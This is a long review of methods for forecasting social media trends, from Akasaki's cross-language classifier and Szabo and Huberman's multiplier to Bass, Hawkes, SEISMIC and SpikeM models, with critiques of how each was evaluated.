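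The table also shows that the shape of the count matters more as time passes. After five minutes there is hardly any curve to analyse, and removing it barely weakens the forecast. Adding information about users and the content of their tweets makes the five-minute forecast slightly worse.

### Predicting whether a trend will cross languages

Akasaki tried to forecast a different kind of take-off, in which a trend crosses between English and Japanese on X. The candidates were topics whose Wikipedia articles first appeared between 2012 and 2023. Akasaki dropped names that X users had mentioned before 2011, since these probably also had another meaning.

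For each trend, the model received data from both languages for the first day, the first week and the first month. The data covered the number of posts and how steeply it rose, the text of up to 100 posts per language in each period, the posters' profiles, the opening of the Wikipedia article, and the article's page views. Software turned the text into lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages, which let Akasaki train one model on trends going in both directions. The model was a large set of small decision trees, each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

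Akasaki trained the classifier on trends up to 2021 and tested it on trends from 2022. The results are given as macro F1, which averages the F1 for topics that crossed into another language and the F1 for topics that did not, on a scale of 0 to 100. Of the English-language trends, 21% crossed into Japanese. For these trends, always predicting "no" would score 44, and predicting "yes" at random for 21% of topics would score about 50.

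| Method (English to Japanese) | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' method for recurring memes, adapted to X | 63.8 | 68.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 69.2 | 71.7 |
| Akasaki's model | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.1 |

A forecast from post counts alone scored 55.8, not much better than random guessing. It used a different type of model, which predicted the number of future posts and checked whether it passed a threshold, so its low score partly reflects the change of method. The value of each kind of data is clearer from how far the score fell when Akasaki removed it from the full model. Post counts and the text of posts mattered most. The one-month score dropped from 76.1 to 70.0 without the counts and to 70.9 without the text. Removing the Wikipedia opening or the page views lowered it by three to four points, and removing user profiles lowered it by less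 than two.

The one-month model raised about 250 alarms, of which 158 were right (63% precision), and it missed another 101 crossings (61% recall). A record label or game publisher could use such a list to decide which foreign trends to look into, but probably couldn't rely on it alone to decide where to spend a marketing budget. The model correctly flagged the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company. One of its false alarms was *Takopi's Original Sin*, a manga that was a sensation in Japan but had not attracted much attention in English.

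The first-day score is probably more trustworthy than the one-month score. About half of all crossings in the full data set happened within a month, and for those topics Akasaki withheld the later data to keep the crossing itself out of the model's input. If blanks replaced the withheld data, they would have revealed which topics crossed, because only those topics had them. Akasaki does not explain how the model handled the missing data.

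Hindsight may have raised both scores. Akasaki does not say whether the Wikipedia openings date from the time of the trend, and a later version might describe a series as an international success. A release calendar might also have predicted some of the same crossings. Nearly half of the crossing topics were products, a category that includes films and games, and many of these have international release dates.

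Akasaki also tested the harder task of predicting the date, using only the topics that did cross and having the model choose among four periods. For English trends, the F1 was 69 for crossings within a week, 45 for 8 to 31 days, 58 for the rest of the first year and 51 for anything later. *Avengers: Endgame* crossed within a week, while Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, took more than a year. Late crossings often depend on a news event or a launch in a new market, which the first month of posts cannot reveal. Nearly a quarter of all crossings took over a year, so some of the 2022 topics that Akasaki counted as failures may have crossed since.

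The OpenAI language model in the comparison, GPT-4o, is now old. Akasaki used the version available on 1 June 2024 and gave it ten worked examples, the opening of the topic's Wikipedia article and up to 100 posts, but no post counts or page views. It answered questions about 2022 in 2024, so it may have already known which topics became famous abroad, but it still did worse than Akasaki's model. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such prior knowledge in 16 newer models, including some from the Claude 5 and Gemini 3 families. The models' forecasts of share-price direction were 147% better, in relative terms, for dates before their training data ended than for later dates.

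Nobody seems to have repeated Akasaki's test with a 2026 model. Tan and colleagues covered political and economic events, markets, weather and electricity, not social media topics, but they found that giving commercial models checked and dated news improved their forecasts of price direction by a relative 30%. A current model with both the posts and the counts could therefore do considerably better than GPT-4o, but a fair test would need trends that began after the current model's training ended.

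### Twelve hours of Facebook data

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting emerging trends*, reported accuracy of up to 97% in their main comparison of models for predicting popular topics on Facebook. They grouped 35 million posts from February 2021 to January 2022 into topics and gave each topic a score:

score = 0.46 × posts + 0.27 × shares + 0.17 × comments + 0.10 × likes.

The models used data from a topic's first 12 hours to predict whether its final score would exceed 2,500. The final score was the score when the topic stopped spreading, so the predictions had no fixed horizon.

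Only 157 of the 3,570 topics passed the threshold, so always answering "no" would be right 95.6% of the time. Three of the five models were less accurate than that. The most accurate one had a precision of 62% and a recall of 55%. The test set was a fifth of the data and would have contained about 31 popular topics, so the model correctly identified about 17 of them and wrongly flagged about 10 other topics. These results are well above chance, but they are based on few popular topics. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the test topics came later than the training topics.

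The larger problem is how they chose the topics. They removed every topic that had reached more than 80% of its final score in the first 12 hours, reasoning that little was left to predict. This rule alone removed about 60% of the original topics. A forecaster can't apply it at hour 12, because the final score isn't known yet.

The rule also reveals some outcomes to the model. A topic with a score above 2,000 after 12 hours could stay in the data only if it finished above 2,500 (2,000 / 0.8), which made it popular by definition. A model could learn this pattern from the early counts, and early likes, comments and shares were the most important inputs. In live use, a topic could reach 2,100 by hour 12 and stop there. Wu and colleagues do not report how many topics were above 2,000 at 12 hours, or how many had already passed 2,500, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from predicting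 later growth.

### Choosing which topics to test

A more common mistake is to test a method only on topics that became famous. Such a test can measure the method's recall but not its precision, because it includes no failed topics that could set off a false alarm. Suppose an analyst looks back at 50 famous topics and finds that mentions of 45 of them doubled in a single day early on. A rule that predicts fame whenever mentions double in a day would have caught 90% of the famous topics. But if mentions also doubled for 500 of the 5,000 other topics from the same period, the rule would have raised 545 alarms, and only about 8% of them would have been right.

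The same limit applies to data sets made for other purposes. *Forecasting the Buzz* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 7,532 hashtags that had all trended on the Chinese platform Weibo. Such data are reasonable for predicting view counts, the paper's task, but cannot show whether a method can distinguish topics that will trend from those that won't.

Matsuno, Mizuki and Sakaki (2023) argued in *Construction of Evaluation Datasets for Trend Forecasting Studies* that a better test set would contain both trends and non-trends, from many fields, and record how far each trend went and when. They also wanted to define a trend by how many people have heard of something, because searches and posts can rise for seasonal reasons or because of news about a name everyone already knows.

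Researchers built a set of trends for Japan from 400 Wikipedia topics, covering January 2015 to April 2019. In an online survey, about 1,350 reliable respondents said when they had first heard of each topic. A topic counted as a trend if fewer than 30% had heard of it at the start and that share then rose by at least 25 percentage points. Awareness of the figure skater Alina Zagitova, for example, rose from 5% to 84%. The researchers used Google searches only to estimate the timing within each year.

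Eighty topics trended and 320 did not. The 320 included 84 that were already famous, such as *Back to the Future*, which 90% of respondents knew at the start. Including these topics helps identify methods that simply pick the best-known names, since those methods would wrongly select them. The survey also showed that search counts are an imperfect substitute for asking people. The median correlation between yearly changes in searches and in recognition was 0.74 for topics that trended, but only 0.43 for those that did not.

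The set has its own weaknesses. People may misremember when they first heard of something. Matsuno and colleagues also chose the topics partly by their Wikipedia views and edits over the whole period, including the months after a topic took off, to get enough trends. The base rate of 20% is therefore artificial, and a method's precision on this set would overstate its precision in ordinary use. None of the consumer products in the set trended, so the set is a poor test for a retailer.

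A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by fixing the list of candidates in advance. For example, a toy shop could list every new toy with at least 100 posts on 1 June and follow all of them until December, including the ones that nobody mentions again. Of the tests described here, Kong and colleagues' came closest to this, because they chose hashtags using a count that was available at the time.

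## How large will a rising topic grow?

The simplest way to forecast a topic's final size is to multiply its current count by a number learned from earlier topics. More complex methods model how people pass a topic on, compare its growth curve with those of past topics, or analyse the text of the posts. Most of this research predicts the size of a single post, video or discussion thread. Topics are probably harder to predict, because they consist of many posts and can gain new ones whenever something happens offline.

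### Multiplying the early count

Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, studied votes on Digg, a site where users submitted links and voted on them, and views on YouTube. They found that an item's later popularity was roughly its early popularity times a constant:

N(t₂) = r × N(t₁) × e^ξ,

where N(t₁) and N(t₂) are the counts at an early and a later time, r is the same for every item on the site, and ξ is random noise that averages zero. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, so the rule is called log-linear. On Digg, r was 5.92 from the first hour to day 30. On YouTube, it was 2.13 from day 7 to day 30.

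A Digg story with 100 votes after an hour therefore has a forecast of 592. The noise multiplies the forecast, so the error in votes grows with the forecast. If ξ has a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, about two thirds of such stories will end between 359 and 976 votes. For a story with 1,000 early votes, the range is 3,590 to 9,760.

The time of day also affects the early count. Stories that reached Digg's front page at noon collected about 400 votes in two hours, compared with 200 for stories that reached it at midnight. Szabo and Huberman corrected for this by measuring time in votes. One "digg hour" was the time users took to cast 5,478 votes on front-page stories, which was the average number cast in an hour.

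The best multiplier depends on how the forecaster scores errors. Suppose two past stories both ended with 100 votes, but after an hour one had 10 and the other had 30. Their multipliers were 10 and 3.3. The single multiplier that minimises the squared percentage error is 4, which forecasts 40 votes for the first story and 120 for the second. This is well below the average multiplier, 6.7, because a forecast can be too high by any percentage but too low by at most 100%. A method tuned to percentage errors therefore tends to underestimate the items that grow most, which are often the ones a forecaster cares about.

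Szabo and Huberman reported predicting popularity on day 30 with "10% accuracy" from about two hours of data on Digg and ten days on YouTube. Digg stories were mostly news and gained few votes after the first day, while people kept finding YouTube videos through search. The error plots show squared relative error, so if the 10% figure comes from them, the typical miss was about √0.1, or 32%.

The Digg sample was also favourable to forecasting. It included only stories that had reached the front page, about 7% of submissions. Szabo and Huberman then excluded the 11% of front-page stories that got most of their votes in the first hour and stalled. A forecaster could not have excluded these stories at the time, because identifying them requires the final vote count.

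Lerman and Hogg (2010) pointed out in *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News* that the rule does not explain why items grow, and they modelled the behaviour of individual voters instead. They cite earlier work that found that Digg stories with more early votes from fans tended to end up less popular. Two stories with 50 early votes each can therefore have different prospects, depending on how many of those votes came from fans, but the rule gives them the same forecast.

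Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* that early and final popularity were also correlated for Twitter hashtags, Weibo posts and physics papers, and that the correlation rose with longer observation. Part of this is because the final count includes the early count. A forecast made when 90% of the posts have already been made will look accurate even if it is useless for predicting the other 10%.

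### The Bass curve

A fixed multiplier does not allow for a topic running out of new people to reach. The Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new products, does. It divides adopters into people who act on their own and people who copy others:

new adopters per week = (p + q × N / M) × (M − N),

where N is the number of people who have already adopted, M is the number who ever will, p is the rate of independent adoption and q is the strength of imitation. Growth speeds up as N rises, because there are more people to copy, and then slows as M − N shrinks.

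The forecaster wants to know M but can learn very little about it from the early data. The table compares two made-up crazes. The first has M = 100,000, p = 0.02 and q = 0.40, and the second has M = 200,000, p = 0.01 and q = 0.39.

| Week | New adopters, final total 100,000 | New adopters, final total 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,744 | 2,752 |
| 3 | 3,713 | 3,762 |
| 4 | 4,928 | 5,094 |
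| 5 | 6,369 | 6,810 |
| 8 | 10,597 | 14,267 |

After four weeks the two differ by about 3%, which ordinary fluctuations would easily hide, yet one will end up twice as large as the other. Forecasters can narrow the range by taking M from another source, such as the number of people who own a compatible games console. The model also assumes that each person adopts once, which is reasonable for first purchases but less so for posts, since one fan can post every day.

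### Hawkes models and SEISMIC

A Hawkes model, also called a self-exciting model, treats each post as something that can trigger more posts. Researchers first used such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of posting at time *t* is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ n × φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ(t) is the rate of posts prompted by outside events, such as news reports, and the sum covers every earlier post. Each earlier post, made at time tᵢ, triggers n further posts on average, and φ describes how the delays are spread out.

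If n is 0.8, 100 outside-driven posts trigger 80 more, which trigger 64 more, and so on. The total is 100 + 80 + 64 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500. If n is 0.9, the total is 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so overestimating n by 0.1 here doubles the forecast. Errors matter more as n approaches 1. Raising n from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total again, to 2,000. If n is 1 or above, the sum has no finite value. Real topics stop growing, so n must fall at some point, but the formula does not predict when.

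Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, adapted the model to a cascade, the chain of reposts that starts from one post. Their model lets the chance of a retweet change over time and takes into account how many followers each retweeter has. Its basic forecast is

final retweets = R + p × (N − Nₑ) / (1 − p × n*),

where R is the number of retweets so far, p is the current chance that a follower who sees the tweet retweets it, and n* is the average number of followers. N is the total number of followers of everyone who has posted or retweeted it. Nₑ is the part of that audience that has, in effect, already had time to react.

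Suppose a tweet has 200 retweets and a total audience of 100,000, of whom 60,000 have had time to react. Then p is about 200 / 60,000, or 1 in 300. The other 40,000 should produce about 133 retweets directly. If n* is 200, each retweet leads to 200 / 300 = 0.67 more on average, so the 133 grow to 133 / (1 − 0.67) = 400, and the forecast is 200 + 400 = 600 retweets. If p were 10% higher, the forecast would be 750.

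In practice, Zhao and colleagues shrank the projected growth using correction factors learned from a week of past tweets. They also set n* to 20, after finding that its value made little difference to accuracy. One hour after the original tweet, the corrected formula gives about 280 retweets in the example instead of 600. Much of its accuracy therefore comes from these corrections, although the abstract describes the model as requiring no training.

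Zhao and colleagues tested their method on all of Twitter's data for a month in late 2011. Once a tweet had 50 retweets, they forecast how many it would have after 14 days. The median error was 25% ten minutes after the original tweet and 15% after an hour, when one forecast in twenty was still off by more than 62%. The median error was about 30% lower than that of rival methods, including the log-linear rule, which implies that the log-linear rule had a median error of about 21% after an hour.

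Starting at 50 retweets is fair, because a forecaster can see when a tweet reaches that number, but it makes the task easier than forecasting from the first few retweets. The median tweet in the training data ended with 110 retweets, so it already had almost half its final count when the forecasts began. The ten-minute result also covers only tweets that had reached 50 retweets within ten minutes.

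SEISMIC could also produce a shortlist, and after ten minutes its list of 500 tweets included 78 of the 100 that ended up with the most retweets. One of the top five was a tweet about the death of Muammar Gaddafi that mentioned Justin Bieber. A forecast based on the earlier retweets could not have anticipated that Chevrolet's account would retweet it about half an hour after it appeared, possibly prolonging its spread.

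*Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter* (2018), one of several later refinements, reported better forecasts than SEISMIC with a model that is easier to simulate and to check against the data. All of these models follow the spread of one tweet. To forecast a whole topic, an analyst would also have to predict μ(t), the posts that outside events will prompt.

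### Will it double?

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, asked the simpler question of whether a Facebook photo with *k* reshares would reach the median final size of all photos reshared at least *k* times. Half do by definition, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

This turns out to be the same as asking whether the number of reshares will double. The sizes of large cascades roughly follow a power law, in which the share of cascades with at least k reshares that go on to reach size x is (k / x)^(α − 1). Setting this share to one half gives

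x = k × 2^(1 / (α − 1)).

On Facebook α was close to 2, so the median final size x is twice the current size k. The result should hold on some other platforms too. Zhou and colleagues estimated α at 1.92 for large Twitter hashtags, which puts the median at 2.1 times the current size, and at 2.04 for large Weibo cascades, which puts it at 1.9 times.

With this question, a model can't score well by always answering "no", as it could if successes were rare. Guessing is right half the time at every cascade size, so small and large cascades can be compared fairly. Using public photos uploaded in June 2013 with at least five reshares, Cheng and colleagues found that predictions were well above chance and became more accurate as cascades grew. Fast early reshares predicted growth, as did breadth, meaning many people resharing directly from the original instead of in a long chain. Information about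 the photo and its author became less useful as a cascade grew, while timing stayed about as useful.

Correctly predicting that a photo's reshares will double still leaves its final size very uncertain. A photo with 10 reshares that doubles might end with 20 or 20,000. Large cascades are also rare. Getting from 5 reshares to 5,120 takes ten doublings, and if each has a 50% chance, only about one photo in 1,000 will reach that size. An advertiser choosing which of several growing posts to promote could use a doubling forecast, but a shop deciding how many units to order would need a numerical estimate.

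Predicting exact popularity is generally harder than sorting items into classes. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model classified items with 84% accuracy but predicted their exact popularity poorly. They give no baseline for the 84%.

### Matching past curves and pretrained models

Another approach looks for past curves that began in a similar way and makes no assumptions about how people influence each other. In *Event Early Embedding*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2017) took the first 24 hours of a burst in a Twitter hashtag and found past bursts with similar counts and wording. They combined the past curves to match the new burst's first day, and used the combined curve after that day as the forecast. If half of burst A plus half of burst B fits the first day, and A and B later gained 1,000 and 3,000 posts, the forecast is 2,000 more posts.

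Combining counts with wording worked better than using either alone, but the test cannot show how good the forecasts were. Liu and colleagues compared the method only with versions of itself. They chose the number of past bursts to combine, 35, using the same 200 bursts they tested the method on. They also included only bursts that lasted more than 48 hours, which nobody could know after 24 hours.

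Pretrained time-series models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, do something similar on a much larger scale. Developers train one network on a large collection of series from many fields, and it can then forecast a new series without further training. Early versions mostly used a single series, but *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) describes newer ones that can also use other variables without retraining. For a topic, these variables could include a film's release date or a planned advertising campaign.

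Simple baselines can still beat these models. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) compared several of them with a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle, such as the previous day, on data from cloud-computing services. The naive forecast was more accurate on every dataset and at every horizon, typically with about half of TimesFM's error. Cloud usage can have strong daily cycles, which favour this baseline, but a new topic has no earlier cycle to repeat.

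*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) compared two small pretrained Chronos models with four classical methods on 36 series from fields such as finance, energy and weather. It found that the strength of a series' trend helps predict when the pretrained models will outperform the classical methods. This is not direct evidence about social media. The nearest comparison is Rafe and colleagues' test on search terms, where persistence beat a ridge regression, which is not a pretrained model.

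Pretrained time-series models, like language models, may have been trained on the outcomes of past crazes, because their training data can include old search or page-view records. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) discusses this kind of leakage.

A forecaster also needs to know how uncertain a forecast is. A model's 80% ranges should contain the actual outcome about 80% of the time. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a comparison of TimesFM-3 with classical models, cites a finding by Adler and colleagues (2026) that the stated ranges of five pretrained models became less reliable the further ahead they forecast. A better model would not remove all of this uncertainty, because the two crazes in the Bass table have nearly the same counts for the first four weeks, and any method that sees only those counts will give them nearly the same forecast.

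### Language models and Weibo hashtags

Language models can use a topic's content, which may help when there is little growth data to analyse. Xu and colleagues tried this with BuzzProphet, a system that predicts how many views a hashtag will get on Weibo from its wording and the time it was posted, without any early counts. All the hashtags in the data had trended between September and November 2024. Xu and colleagues trained the system on the first 80% and tested it on the last 20%.

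The researchers first gave language models a few examples and asked them for a numerical prediction. Then they asked the models to write about the hashtag's topic, likely audience and timing, and added this text to the input of regression models. The table shows results for CatBoost, the best of these regression models. Rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and around 0 if it is no better than random. Error is the root mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, which gives extra weight to large misses.

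| Method | Rank correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for a number | 0.079 | 1.599 |
| o3-mini, asked for a number | 0.065 | 1.813 |
| CatBoost alone | 0.332 | 1.035 |
| CatBoost with GPT-4o's reasoning | 0.380 | 1.020 |
| CatBoost with o3-mini's reasoning | 0.387 | 1.018 |

The reasoning helped to rank the hashtags but reduced the error by less than 2%. A correlation of 0.33 suggests that CatBoost alone explained about a tenth of the variation. If so, predicting the average for every hashtag would give an error of about 1.09, only slightly worse than the best result and far better than asking GPT-4o or o3-mini directly. Xu and colleagues did not report that baseline. If the values are natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the best system's typical forecast was still too high or too low by a factor of about 2.2.

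Xu and colleagues illustrate the system with a hashtag about the singer Cyndi Wang, which got about 54 million views. The regression model alone predicted 8 million, and BuzzProphet predicted 36 million. This is a large improvement, but in a single, hand-picked case. Most of the gain across the test came from comments on topic and audience. Comments on timing added little, probably because the regression model already had the posting time.

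### Threads on Bluesky and Reddit

In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a test called MMG-Pop from discussion threads on Bluesky and three Reddit communities. They used the opening post and early replies to predict six outcomes, including a thread's final number of posts and the likes on its opening post. Their model, MMG-PopNet, combines text, images, timing and the pattern of who replied to whom.

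The table shows how well it predicted the final number of posts. R² is the share of the variation that the forecasts explain, here on a logarithmic scale. Predicting the average for every thread would score 0, and perfect forecasts would score 1.

| Dataset | Observation windows (minutes) | Share of final posts visible in the longest window | R² from the opening post | R² in the longest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
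| Bluesky | 2, 10, 20 | 23% | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| r/AMA | 15, 30, 60 | 27% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| r/Gaming | 20, 50, 90 | 14% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| r/Futurology | 30, 90, 180 | 16% | 0.14 | 0.75 |

The opening post alone predicted a thread's final size poorly, and the first replies improved the forecasts considerably. On r/Futurology, the typical error fell from a factor of about 4.6 to about 2.1 after three hours. Even then, a thread with a forecast of 100 posts could easily end with 50 or 200.

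MMG-PopNet had the lowest average error for all six outcomes, 4.6% to 17% below the next-best model. Its advantage on thread size mostly disappeared at the longest windows in two of the Reddit communities. Graph-LSTM, an older type of network that also uses the reply structure, had an R² of 0.75 on r/Futurology and was slightly ahead of MMG-PopNet on r/Gaming.

Sahu and colleagues compared their model only with other machine-learning models. They list Szabo and Huberman's rule among earlier methods but did not test it, so it is unclear how much any of these networks improves on multiplying the number of early replies. They also removed threads that ended within the observation window, to avoid trivial cases, but a forecaster watching a quiet thread after ten minutes doesn't know whether it has ended. The removed threads are also the ones for which a persistence forecast would be exactly right.

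Timing was the most useful information for predicting thread size. Removing it raised the prediction error on r/Gaming and r/Futurology by 18.7% on average. That figure is probably too high, because the results without timing were erratic in one setting, r/Gaming at 50 minutes. Excluding that setting, the increase was about 10%, still more than from removing the reply structure (6%), the text (4%) or the images (3%). Text was the most useful information for predicting likes.

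Training one model on all four datasets sharply reduced the errors on Reddit. On r/Futurology, the squared error for thread size fell by almost half even when the model saw only the opening post. The gain from adding other communities is surprisingly large. The same thread can appear in several observation windows, so it would be worth checking that no thread was in the training data for one window and the test data for another.

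Sahu and colleagues also tested three language models, giving each the early thread in a structured format. They tried a plain request and a request that included four similar threads and their outcomes. They also gave the two models with downloadable weights extra training on the task. The table shows the squared error for thread size on r/Futurology after three hours.

| Model | Plain request | With four examples | With extra training |
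|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.63 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 2.51 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.24 | 1.61 | Not tested |

MMG-PopNet's error was 0.70 with the same limit of 25 early posts per thread. Its R² in the main test implies that predicting the average for every thread would give an error of about 2.25, so the plain requests were no better than predicting the average. Examples and extra training both helped. Given only the opening post, Qwen and Gemma had exactly the same error for thread size, 9.238, possibly because both returned the current count of one post.

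These results are poor evidence about what language models can do now. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini were available by January 2025, and the Qwen and Gemma models are small, with about 8 billion and 12 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and can write and run their own statistical code, which would address the weakness with numbers that both studies found. A more useful test would give a current model both the text and the early counts, then compare its forecasts with those from Szabo and Huberman's multiplier.

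## When will a trend peak and fade?

A trend peaks when it runs short of new people to reach, or when people lose interest faster than others join. Early growth gives little information about either. For example, the two made-up crazes in the Bass table gain nearly the same number of adopters over the first four weeks, but the smaller one peaks in week 9 and the larger one in week 11.

Outside events also make trends harder to forecast, because they can restart attention to a topic that has already faded. *Why cannot long-term cascade be predicted?* describes pairs of posts that were similarly popular early on, but only one post in each pair had a later burst. Forecast errors were largest for posts with strong later bursts and smallest for posts with none.

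### Exponential and power-law decay

Attention usually falls in one of two ways. In exponential decay, the daily number of posts about a topic drops by the same percentage every day. In power-law decay, the number of posts on day *t* after the peak is proportional to 1/t^p, so the daily percentage drop shrinks over time.

Two days after a topic peaks, a forecaster can't tell from post counts alone whether it is decaying exponentially or following a power law. Suppose two topics each get 1,000 posts on the first day after their peak and 500 on the second. If the first topic decays exponentially, it will get about 2 posts on day 10. If the second follows a power law with p = 1, it will get 100 posts on day 10 and 33 on day 30.

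Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, studied daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% had little activity or varied randomly. The other 500,000 or so had bursts followed by power-law decay, and Crane and Sornette explained the speed of the decay with a Hawkes model. They assumed that the chance of a person acting on a recommendation or news report after a delay *t* is proportional to 1/t^(1+θ).

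If an outside event causes a burst and few viewers pass the video on, views fall with an exponent of 1 + θ. If each view instead prompts about one more, the extra views prolong the decline, and the exponent is 1 − θ. If word of mouth built the burst, the exponent is 1 − 2θ. Setting θ to 0.4 gives exponents of 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which match the most common values in the data. The last two columns below follow from these exponents.

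| Type of burst | Share of all views on the peak day | Exponent | Day 7 views, relative to day 1 | Day 30 views, relative to day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | 80% or more | 1.4 | 7% | 1% |
| Outside shock, much sharing | 20–80% | 0.6 | 31% | 13% |
| Word of mouth | 20% or less | 0.2 | 68% | 51% |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of each video's views that came on its peak day. Videos that fade quickly tend to have a high share, so the sorting partly produces the different exponents. Better evidence is that the videos with the slowest decay also grew the most before their peak, as the model predicts. Deschatres and Sornette (2005) had similarly found, in *The Dynamics of Book Sales*, that sales peaks that built up gradually declined more slowly than sudden ones.

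A forecaster can see at the peak whether views rose suddenly or gradually, but this doesn't distinguish the two kinds of outside shock, because both start suddenly. A week later, daily views have fallen to 7% of their peak for one kind and 31% for the other. The peak day's share of total views would distinguish them, but the total isn't known until the video has faded.

### The SpikeM model

Crane and Sornette's model has no limit on the number of people who can join in. Matsubara, Sakurai and colleagues (2012), in *Rise and Fall Patterns of Information Diffusion*, added one. In the basic version of their model, SpikeM, each person posts at most once, and the number of new posts in the next hour is

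ΔB(n + 1) = U(n) × Σ [ΔB(t) + S(t)] × β × (n + 1 − t)^(−1.5),

where U(n) is the number of people who have not yet posted, ΔB(t) is the number who posted in hour *t*, S(t) is the size of any outside shock, and β is how contagious the topic is. The sum covers every hour since the shock, and the power of −1.5 makes older posts less influential. The basic version also has a small term for background noise, and the full version adds a daily cycle. The resulting curve has an exponential rise and a power-law fall.

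With a pool of 1,000 people, a β of 0.001 and a shock equivalent to 10 posts, the model gives 10.0, 13.4 and 18.4 posts in the first three hours. At the start, each post will eventually prompt about 2.6 others, because 1 + 2^(−1.5) + 3^(−1.5) + … is about 2.6. Once 62% of the pool has posted, each new post prompts fewer than one other, so the spike must start to fall by then.

As with the Bass curve, a pool twice as large can produce nearly the same early counts. With 2,000 people and a β of 0.0005, there are 10.0, 13.5 and 18.7 posts in the first three hours.

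Matsubara and colleagues showed that SpikeM can fit many past spikes closely, but fitting a complete curve is much easier than forecasting one. They published forecast errors for only two phrases from American politics in 2008, including "you can put lipstick on a pig". They fitted the model to the first 54 hours and forecast the tail of each spike over roughly the next five days, so they did not test whether it could predict the date of the peak. The errors were 34% and 37% lower than those of an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from recent ones and whose forecasts fell quickly to zero in this test.

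*A Comprehensive Low and High-level Feature Analysis for Early Rumor Detection* (2017) found that the model fit far worse with only the first 10 hours of data on a story than with the full 48.

Matsubara and colleagues also forecast searches for two Harry Potter films. They took the pool size and β from an earlier film in the series and estimated the new shock from searches made between eight and two weeks before each release. On their graph, the forecasts look close to the actual search volumes, but the researchers gave the model the release dates, which largely determined when searches would peak.

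### Copying the curves of similar topics

A forecaster can also look up how long similar topics lasted. Althoff, Borth and colleagues did this with Wikipedia page views in *Analysis and Forecasting of Trending Topics in Online Media Streams* (2014). They collected nearly 3,000 trending topics from lists on Google, Twitter and Wikipedia between September 2011 and September 2012, and tested their forecasts on the top 200. Some of these trended more than once, which gave 516 cases. Most lasted less than nine days, and few lasted more than 14.

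On the day a topic appeared on a list, the system looked for other topics in the same Wikipedia categories, 95 on average. It compared the new topic's page views over the previous 60 days with every 60-day stretch in the older records and chose the three closest matches. It then scaled the views that followed each match to the new topic's latest count and used their median as the forecast. If the three scaled curves had 8,000, 10,000 and 30,000 views five days later, the forecast for that day would be 10,000.

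Althoff and colleagues' main result was an average percentage error of 45% to 19% "for time periods of up to 14 days". The error was 45% for forecasts made on the day a topic emerged, averaged over all 14 days, and 19% for forecasts made 13 days later, when only one day was left to predict. Both figures exclude the worst 5% of cases, which the researchers treated as outliers.

In *Analysis and Forecasting of Trending Topics in Online Media*, the master's thesis on which the paper is based, Althoff (2013) compared the method with more baselines. The errors below are root mean squared errors in thousands of daily page views.

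| Forecast | On the day of emergence (14 days ahead) | After 3 days (11 days left) | After 7 days (7 days left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the last 14 days | 86.9 | 48.5 | 23.1 |
| Persistence | 63.2 | 33.1 | 17.4 |
| Simple autoregressive model | 50.1 | 27.8 | 15.9 |
| Median curve of all trends | 48.1 | 24.9 | 18.1 |
| Matches from the top 200 trends | 40.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Matches from similar topics | 41.0 | 17.9 | 11.5 |

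On the first day, the method's error was 35% lower than persistence but only 15% lower than the median curve of all trends. Persistence is a weak baseline at that point because it assumes a sudden spike will last two weeks. Restricting the search to similar topics helped on the first day when Althoff averaged the matches, but not in this version, which takes their median. The restriction helped more clearly after three days.

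The method did particularly well on events with many precedents. It predicted a sudden peak in interest in the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a martial arts competition, because more than a hundred earlier events had produced similar curves. For *The Hunger Games*, the first forecast missed a peak, but the next day's forecast captured both that peak and the second one.

Some of the inputs might not have been available at the time of the forecast. For the American football coach Joe Paterno, the system found other people who had died of lung cancer, but Wikipedia's categories could list his cause of death only after he died. Althoff and colleagues also chose the 200 topics by their prominence over the whole year, so the test provides little evidence about trends that faded almost at once.

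### Predicting the hour of the peak

In *Predicting Key Events in the Popularity Evolution of Online Information* (2017), Hu, Hu and colleagues predicted when Twitter hashtags would burst, peak and fade. They defined the burst as the hour with the largest increase from the previous hour, the peak as the hour with the highest count, and the fade as the hour with the largest drop from the previous hour. The hashtag "#signedtoyoungmoney" had hourly counts of 230, 2,090, 2,905, 1,245 and 466, so it burst in hour 2, peaked in hour 3 and faded in hour 4. By this definition, a hashtag can fade while it is still much more popular than when it started, as this one did with a count more than five times that of hour 1.

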